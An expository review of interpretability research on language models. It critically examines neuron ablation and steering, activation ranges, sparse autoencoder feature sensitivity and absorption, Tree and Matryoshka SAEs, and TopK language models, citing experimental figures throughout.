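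Showing that neurons are specific to a concept also requires testing unrelated concepts. After removing the neurons for rain, a researcher should check whether the model can still write about tax law. The ablation of sense-selective neurons included a similar test by measuring both senses of each word, but Wilam's ablation of the neurons for Python constructs did not.

The output also has to stay fluent. Wu and colleagues, who studied number neurons in 17 models, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards Paris by adding a vector to the residual stream. When the vector was 20% as long as the residual stream, the model put a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower into an everyday story. At 35%, it wrote "Parisian" over and over. The second result would score higher if the test only counted words about Paris. Setting the most selective single MLP neuron for a concept to a fixed value also degraded the text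 and did not produce the concept, whereas steering with a direction across the whole residual stream did produce it.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that random directions also promote the tokens that respond to a concept, as long as the text stays fluent. To show an effect specific to rain, even in fluent text, steering towards rain therefore has to promote rain-related tokens more than a random change of the same size does.

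Finally, the test should use prompts that weren't used to find the neurons, because a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that fit its prompts by luck. In a representative model, Wu and colleagues' measure of how well single neurons separate a concept from others fell from about 6 on the data used to select the neurons to about 2 on new data. The experiment that suppressed knowledge neurons has a related weakness, because it reused the answers from the search.

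Even a well-controlled intervention doesn't show that the selected neurons are the only ones that could produce the effect. In another experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the two-step question. Qwen3-1.7B then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". It made the same kind of switch in 9 of 11 cases, while random neurons never caused one.

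Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. For *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba". Some cases had two groups of neurons, with none in common, that could each reverse the preference. This happened in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Two researchers could therefore publish lists of neurons that don't overlap, and both lists could have the reported effect.

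Part of the effect also came from general disruption. Even copying activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba removed about 85% to 92% of the preference for the right answer.

### A range of activation for each concept

Ablation treats the whole neuron as either belonging to a concept or not. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose dividing up the neuron's activations instead. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, mostly near the end of the model, rather than MLP neurons. For each category of text, they ranked the coordinates by the average size of their activations and called the top ones salient.

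The salient coordinates for one category were often salient for others. In GPT-2, the top 30% for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 30%. Much of the overlap probably comes from coordinates that are highly active on all text, since the ranking uses raw activation without subtracting a control.

The values of these coordinates were more informative than their ranking. Within one category, a coordinate's activations roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different categories often had different centres. Haider and colleagues therefore assign each concept a range,

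$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the coordinate's activations on texts with the concept. If the activations follow a bell curve, this range contains about 99% of them.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on texts about rain and 4 on texts about tax law, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. If each concept's range extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of its average, the range is 1.25 to 2.75 for rain and 3.25 to 4.75 for tax law. Setting the neuron to zero on all texts removes its contribution to both concepts. Setting it to zero only when its activation is between 1.25 and 2.75 removes its contribution to rain but keeps its contribution to tax law. This works only if the ranges are far enough apart. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the range for rain would be 0 to 4, which would include about half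 of the activations for tax law.

In this example, a high activation doesn't identify the rain prompts. A threshold of 3 would select only the tax prompts, and a threshold of 1 would select both kinds. Average precision would also miss the neuron, because every tax prompt would rank above every rain prompt. With equal numbers of each, the neuron's average precision for rain would be about 0.31, worse than the 0.5 expected from random order. Yet activations between 1.25 and 2.75 identify the rain prompts almost perfectly. A method that looks for high activations could therefore miss a neuron that reliably responds to a concept with a middling activation.

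To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues had models sort texts into categories, then tried to remove one category at a time. They set each of the top 50% of coordinates in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B to zero, either on every text or only when its value was within the target category's range. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and categories | Target, all values | Target, range only | Other categories, all values | Other categories, range only |
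|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The two methods were bound to do similar damage to the target category, because nearly all of its activations fall within its own range. For encyclopedia topics in GPT-2, acting within the range cut the loss in other categories from 15.4 points to 1.5. It also helped in Llama, but the other categories still lost between 48 and 66 points, so the intervention was far from specific there.

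The ranges were much less distinct in Llama. Haider and colleagues found that in BERT, activations overlapped by less than 25% in 86% of the comparisons between pairs of encyclopedia topics. In Llama, only 4% of the comparisons between pairs of emotions showed so little overlap, and 42% showed an overlap above 75%. BERT and GPT-2 had received extra training to sort texts into exactly these categories, while Llama only had a few examples in its prompt. Such training is likely to separate the categories near the output, so the neat ranges may be partly a product of the training rather than a general property of language models.

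Zeroing the coordinates only when their activations fell within a range also had milder side effects than zeroing them on every text. Zeroing them on every text raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8, while limiting the change to the range raised it to only about 8. The limited change left accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost unchanged at about 53%. Weakening activations within the range, instead of setting them to zero, raised perplexity by only 0.4 to 0.6 on the encyclopedia topics.

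Still, perplexity rose in every case, so ordinary text also produces activations within these ranges. An activation of 2 may distinguish text about rain from text about tax law, but text about other subjects may produce the same activation. The experiments compare the categories within one dataset, which is a much easier test than comparing a concept with all other text.

### Personality traits in a probe and in the answers

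Changing a concept's neurons can affect what researchers measure inside a model much more than it affects the model's output. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, studied the Big Five, a standard division of personality into extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it which trait each statement describes. The study therefore concerns the model's concepts of the traits, not its own personality.

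To find the neurons for a trait, the researchers recorded each MLP neuron's value at the last token, before the nonlinear function. They then used average precision to score how well that value separated the trait's statements from the rest. Each trait has 12 of the 60 statements, so a random ordering would score about 0.25. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and with so few statements, many could score well by chance.

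The neurons selected for different traits overlapped much less than random sets would. The selection method makes this likely, so the low overlap isn't strong evidence for specificity. A neuron scores well for extraversion only if its activations rank the extraversion statements above those for the other four traits, so it can't also score well for agreeableness. Even neurons with random activations would show some of this separation. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their method doesn't look for neurons that serve several traits.

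They then tried to make the model treat a statement about one trait as if it were about another. They raised the neurons for the target trait to the 99th percentile of their usual values and lowered the neurons for the true trait to the 1st percentile. They measured the result with a linear probe that predicts the trait from the residual stream, and with the model's own answer.

Harada and Hamada easily shifted the probe's output by changing 30% of the neurons in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate. For some traits, the probe then gave the target trait more than 80% of the time and seldom gave a third trait. Boosting alone also produced few unintended traits. Suppression alone mostly scattered the output among the other traits, as expected, since it removes evidence for the true trait without adding evidence for any other.

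The model's answers were harder to shift. Changing the same share of neurons in layer 16 had almost no effect on them. Harada and Hamada had to change 30% of the model's MLP neurons, or about 138,000, and even then the model answered with the target trait only about half the time at best. Extraversion was the easiest target. When the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model often answered "Extraversion" instead. Targeting conscientiousness or open-mindedness had little effect.

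The probe reads the residual stream in the layer where the changed neurons write, so the change affects it directly. The model's answer also depends on the remaining half of the model, where other neurons and attention heads can counteract the change. The probe was also trained on only about 60 statements, but its input is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so many different directions could separate its training examples. The intervention may have moved the residual stream along a direction that the probe uses and the model doesn't.

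Harada and Hamada attribute the unintended answers to neurons that extraversion shares with other traits. But the model could also tend to answer "Extraversion" when a large part of it is disturbed. Testing random neurons would help separate these explanations, but they report no such test. They also selected the neurons and tested the interventions on the same 60 statements, so the effects on new statements may be weaker.

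### Steering units that most concepts share

Instead of selecting neurons that respond to a concept and then testing their effect, a researcher can search directly for units that produce the concept. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* does this with coordinates of the outputs of attention heads. The search has three steps:

1. Average each unit's activation over prompts with the desired behaviour and subtract its average over prompts without it.
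2. Estimate how much adding this difference to the unit would favour the desired output, by multiplying the difference by the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the unit's activation).
3. Start with the units that have the largest estimates, then repeatedly recalculate the effects with the changes in place, adjusting which units to change and by how much.

The last step matters because the effect of changing one unit depends on which others have changed. The method was first tested on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. On six such tasks, Qwen3 8B averaged 4% accuracy when the prompt contained no examples or instructions. Changing 64 of its 147,456 attention units raised accuracy to 53% without the repeated adjustment and 87% with it.

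Small groups of MLP neurons can also have strong effects. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. In a task that required finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons represented individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

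For broader concepts, *Distributed Sparse Interventions* steered Gemma 2 9B by changing 256 attention units per concept. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. A zero on any of the three made the whole score zero, so a response that only repeated the word "Parisian" would have scored zero. The paper then compared the interventions for 150 concepts that had scored above 0.75.

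Related concepts tended to share units. Grouping the interventions by Jaccard similarity produced 26 clusters containing 135 of the 150 concepts. One cluster combined vulnerability, stigma, personal loss and distressing situations. Another contained music, food, social gatherings and gambling. Not all clusters were coherent, and one with 14 concepts included security, real estate, cities and past-tense verbs.

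The 81 units that appeared in more than 80% of the interventions make up at least a quarter of the units in an average intervention. Two random sets of 256 attention units would typically share less than one unit. The paper suggests that these 81 units support general processes that help the model express whatever concept it is writing about.

A simpler possibility is that some of the 81 units just make Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini wrote the example texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the two sets differ in author as well as in concept, and the author difference is the same for all 150 concepts. Researchers could check this by running the search on GPT-4o-mini texts that share no particular concept and seeing whether it selects the same units.

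A unit that helps to produce a concept may not be specific to it. An intervention can still be specific as a whole, because the other units differ between concepts and the method changes each unit by a separate amount. It could increase a unit's activation for one concept and decrease it for another, much as one neuron can have different activation ranges for rain and tax law. A list of units leaves out these amounts, so it can make two interventions look more alike than they are.

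The steering scores don't show how specific the interventions are, because they measure only whether the target concept appears, not which other concepts appear with it. A more direct test would apply the 81 common units alone, then the remaining units alone, and score the text for the target and for unrelated concepts. If the common units contribute only general changes in style, the remaining units should still produce the target.

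## Whether learned features are more consistent than neurons

Although single neurons often fail to respond consistently to a concept, prompts that share the concept may still share a representation. Under superposition, a model represents rain as a direction in activation space, and each neuron's activation reflects a mixture of many directions. Prompts about rain could then all share a direction, even if no neuron responds to all of them. Testing this requires finding the directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

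### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the vector $x$ at one token position, often the residual stream, into a list of feature activations $f$. The decoder uses that list to rebuild the vector:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU or a close relative, so a feature's activation is zero or positive. A feature's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the classic version, training minimises

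$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases the loss for every active feature. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

An SAE has far more features than the vector has dimensions, so unrelated concepts have less need to share a feature. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about a million features for a vector of 2,304 numbers, and on average only 107 features are active at a token. Sharing also introduces error into the reconstruction. If one feature fired for both rain and tax law, it would add the same direction in both cases, and other features would have to correct for that.

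The loss is a weaker reason to expect features to be consistent. If the rain feature doesn't fire on a text about rain, the reconstruction lacks the rain direction and the loss goes up, unless another feature supplies that direction. The formula doesn't require the same feature to supply it each time.

### Testing features on new texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the assumption for features directly. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it fires on texts similar to the ones that already activate it, and they estimated it in three steps:

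1. Run the model over 2 million tokens and collect 15 short excerpts that activate the feature.
2. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts that keep whatever the excerpts have in common.
3. Run the model on the new texts and count how many activate the feature.

If the excerpts all mention watermelons, for example, the feature should also fire on new sentences about watermelons. The procedure doesn't use the verbal description that most earlier tests relied on, because a poor description can make a reliable feature look unreliable.

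They applied this to 2,061 features of the million-feature SAE, and most did well. But some features that looked easy to interpret were unreliable. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

Ten texts give only a rough score. A feature that fires on 80% of all such texts would score 0.5 or lower in about 3% of ten-text samples, so chance may explain some of the 82. It would score 0.2 or lower in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, so chance can't explain the 23.

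The new texts might also have failed to express the same concept as the originals. To check, annotators compared single texts with a feature's excerpts without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. The failures are therefore mostly due to the features rather than flaws in the new texts. One known artefact is that failures were more common when the crucial word came within the first six tokens, where the model has little context, as it did in about 30% of the new texts. This may explain three of the eight cases in which an interpretable feature never fired on its new texts.

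The good average applies only to a selected group of features. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and dropped those with too few activating excerpts. They also dropped features that often stopped firing when an excerpt was cut to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. The second rule makes the test fairer, since a feature that fails on its own shortened excerpts would fail on new ones too. But it also removes features that depend on wider context, which are the most likely to respond to a concept in some settings and not others.

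Starting from a feature's own excerpts also makes the test easier to pass than a test of the original assumption would be. If a feature fires on rain only in novels, the new texts will also read like novels, and the feature will score well despite missing every weather report. Karne's features for sentence content show how such a gap can arise, since they often failed when Serbian was written in a different script.

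No one has run the same test on MLP neurons, so the results don't show how much more reliable features are than neurons. The closest figure for neurons comes from a test that relied on descriptions and used a different model, GPT-2 XL. In that test, 64% of strings covered by a neuron's description activated that neuron.

Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in seven types of SAE on two models. The filter removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the widest SAEs scored lower even though their remaining features were more heavily selected.

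### Why a mathematics feature can miss algebra

Wider SAEs may do worse partly because they learn narrower features. A small SAE may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. A researcher looking for a mathematics feature would then find several that each respond to only part of the subject. Splitting does little harm if the researcher notices it, because the parts are easy to recognise and combine.

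*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome failure called feature absorption. For example, an SAE may have a general mathematics feature that fails to activate on algebra because a separate algebra feature already represents the mathematical content. The general feature's top excerpts are still about mathematics, so they don't reveal the gap.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose every text about mathematics contains the mathematics direction with strength 1, and texts about algebra also contain a perpendicular algebra direction with strength 1. Decoder vectors have length one. The table gives the activations under two solutions that both reconstruct the texts perfectly.

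| Text | Separate features: mathematics, algebra | Sum | Absorption: mathematics, algebra | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Algebra | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Under absorption, the algebra feature's decoder vector points halfway between the two directions, so that feature alone reconstructs the whole vector with an activation of 1.41 (the square root of 2). The mathematics feature does not activate because its encoder subtracts the algebra direction from the mathematics direction, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. This reduces the penalty on algebra texts by 29% without making the reconstruction worse, so training favours the solution in which the mathematics feature misses algebra texts.

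Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a small simulation with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four features. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second occurred only together with the first, the SAE's feature for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present. The first was present in 25% of inputs and the second in 5%, so the SAE's feature for the first missed a fifth of the inputs that contained it. Absorption therefore does not require superposition or a shortage of SAE features, since the simulation had neither.

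To look for absorption in language models, they chose a concept with an indisputable right answer, the first letter of a word. In an SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector is about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about the same amount to that direction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to spell the word far more than ablating any other feature did. When they removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder vector before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

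So the model did represent the concept for "short", and the gap came from the SAE. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations also recognised first letters better than the best single feature of any SAE in the comparison. Features in sparser SAEs tended to be more specific but less consistent, in that they rarely fired on wrong letters but missed many right ones. In SAEs with more active features, they tended to miss fewer right letters but fire on more wrong ones.

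The absorption rate measures how often this happens. Among tokens the linear classifier gets right, it is the share on which none of the main features for a letter fire and one other feature aligned with the letter has by far the largest effect on the spelling. It misses cases where several features contribute or the main feature fires weakly, so it is probably an underestimate. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some for small Qwen and Llama models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The argument applies beyond spelling to any general concept with common special cases. A feature for deception, for example, could fail to fire on some kinds of deception, which would be a serious problem for a monitor that relied on it.

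A strong sparsity penalty can also erase the specific features instead. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for that outcome, in which an SAE has one feature for fruit and none for apples, bananas or pears, and calculates when it is cheaper. If $k$ specific concepts are present, each active feature costs $\lambda$, and leaving out one concept's own detail adds an error of $\alpha^2$, then separate features cost $k\lambda$ and a single shared feature costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$. The two are equal at

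$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the shared fruit feature gives a lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.375. It would then be perfectly consistent, but no feature would distinguish apples from pears.

### Attempts to close the gaps

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn nested groups of features, and even the smallest group must reconstruct the input by itself. If that group has a mathematics feature but no algebra feature, the reconstruction error is large when the mathematics feature doesn't activate on algebra, so training favors a mathematics feature that does.

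Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, instead build the relation between general and specific features into the architecture. Each specific feature (the child) has an assigned general feature (the parent) and can fire only when its parent does:

$$f_c^{*}(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^{*}(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If algebra is a child of mathematics, the algebra feature can no longer activate without the mathematics feature. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs both had less splitting and absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs. A third design, which uses matching pursuit to pick features one at a time, had more of both. It also reconstructed the activations best, so good reconstruction does not guarantee consistent features.

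Firing together doesn't guarantee a shared meaning either. One general feature fired mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but also fired weakly whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. A test that only checks whether the parent is active would classify political parties as a kind of time. Another feature was active on 20% of all tokens, so it passed as the parent of many unrelated features. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the decoder vectors of both parent and child to align with the specific concept's direction, as estimated by a separate classifier. Some pairs in their SAEs still fail this requirement, and the strict structure leaves more features that never fire.

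Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs also become less sensitive as they get wider.

### How far concepts separate

An SAE should improve both consistency and specificity. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined specificity in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They used five sets of categories, such as news topics and parts of speech, to compare SAE features with what they call neurons, which are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model.

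They first took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each category and counted how many were common to all the categories. In Gemma 2 2B, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs shared about 38% of their top coordinates, but only 18% of their top features in an SAE with 16,000 features. That is a clear improvement, although 18% is still a lot of overlap for four different parts of speech.

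A unit that is active for several categories may still distinguish them by how strongly it fires, as some neurons do with their activation ranges. The researchers therefore compared a unit's full distribution of activations in each category. Let $f_i$ be the distribution for category $i$ of $k$, $M$ the average of all $k$ distributions, and $H$ the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The unit's separability is

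$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$D$ is 0 when the distributions are identical, since mixing them adds no spread, and 1 when they don't overlap. The average $D$ across units in Gemma was 0.31 to 0.41 for the coordinates, depending on the categories, and 0.45 to 0.71 for an SAE with 65,000 features.

Some of this gain may come from how the score works for rare features. Any unit that is active for only one category scores 1, so a feature that fired on a single text about sport would count as perfectly separable even if it missed every other text about sport. Sparse features are much more likely to score 1 this way than coordinates that are active on everything.

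The next experiment is more informative because it measures an effect on the model. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one category at a time with a method called attenuation via posterior probabilities. For each activation $x$, the method estimates the probability that it came from the target category $i$, assuming that all categories are equally common, and weakens the activation by that proportion:

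$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_{m} f_m(x)}, \qquad \tilde{x} = \begin{cases} \left(1-\pi_i(x)\right)x & \text{if } |x-\mu_i| \le 2.5\,\sigma_i \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations in the target category. In the earlier example, the unit's activations follow bell curves centred on 2 for rain and 4 for tax law, both with a standard deviation of 0.8. The new method reduces activations by different amounts instead of zeroing the whole range for rain. It reduces an activation of 2 to about 0.08, because it almost certainly came from rain. It halves an activation of 3, which could have come from either, and lowers 3.9 only to about 3.7.

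The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, in percentage points, for the coordinates and the 65,000-feature SAE.

| Categories | Target, coordinates | Others, coordinates | Target, features | Others, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| News topics | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| Emotions | 6.6 | 1.5 | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
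| Types of name | 9.2 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 3.3 |

Intervening on features removed much more of the target category than intervening on neurons did, usually with little damage to the other categories. For parts of speech, however, the other categories lost nearly half as much as the target.

The advantage of features over coordinates depends on the gentle method. When the researchers set the selected features to zero, accuracy on the target part of speech and accuracy on the others both fell by 67.6 points. Across 40 comparisons in Gemma, features were more selective than coordinates in 38 with the gentle method, but in only 19 with zeroing. Many SAE features therefore still serve several categories, as do the features that respond equally to both senses of a word. Their advantage is mainly that their activation levels distinguish the categories better.

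In the larger of the two models, a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the gentle method also raised perplexity more when it changed features (by 1.3 to 7.1) than when it changed coordinates (by 0.03 to 0.27). In Gemma, the rise was below 0.6 for both.

### The case for ordinary neurons

The coordinates in that comparison are a weak baseline, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* similarly criticizes earlier work on circuits for comparing SAE features with the outputs of MLP blocks rather than with the neurons inside them.

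The paper repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B on the choice between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" or "are" after "The parents". It scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and replaced all the others with their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

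where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with the same faithfulness. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features until the researchers switched to a more accurate way of scoring units. About 200 neurons then came close to a faithfulness of 1 on 40 new pairs, and the advantage of SAEs was gone.

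Single neurons could also have a consistent effect. The paper used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled one neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value. For most of the questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

These results support the claim about effect. They also partly support the claim about a stable set, since the 200 neurons worked on sentences not used to select them, though those sentences followed the same few templates. The paper didn't test whether the neurons also activate on unrelated text, so the neurons in a small circuit could each have many other functions. Its case against SAEs is mostly practical. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, are prone to feature splitting and absorption, and need extra training for every version of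 a model, while neurons are already part of the model.

### Building sparsity into the model

When an SAE has no reliable feature for a concept, it can be hard to tell whether the SAE missed it or the model never represented it separately. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, avoid the question by training language models whose own internal vectors are sparse. In all but the last two layers, only the 64 largest coordinates of the hidden state stay active:

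$$y_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \text{ is among the 64 largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary nonlinear function such as ReLU. The models have up to 24 layers and 2,048 coordinates, which the paper calls neurons. Training starts without the restriction and introduces it gradually.

The coordinates became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each coordinate's activation spreads over the vocabulary, using an entropy that is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. In the 24-layer models, this entropy was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers, compared with 8 to 9.5 in most layers of an ordinary model. One coordinate came to respond to the token "work" in nearly every layer. Researchers could follow it through training because its position never changes, whereas an SAE would have to relearn its features at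 each checkpoint.

Raising a single coordinate changed what the models wrote, but the result was not always usable text. Raising a coordinate for numbers turned a story that began "Once upon a time" into a jumble of number words. The story that repeated "Parisian" had the same weakness.

The entropy measures how specific a coordinate is to particular tokens, not whether the "work" coordinate fires on every mention of work, or on "job" and "employment". The limit of 64 active coordinates could even make a coordinate less consistent, because it is inactive whenever 64 others are larger, however strongly the text expresses its concept. The limit may also favor using fewer coordinates, which causes absorption, since a model that represents algebra with one coordinate instead of two can activate another for something else.

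The models also lost more ability than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes their performance as comparable to that of ordinary models, but the largest model's accuracy fell from 64% to 33% on a set of easy science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, its accuracy fell from 37% to 28%, which is also close to guessing.
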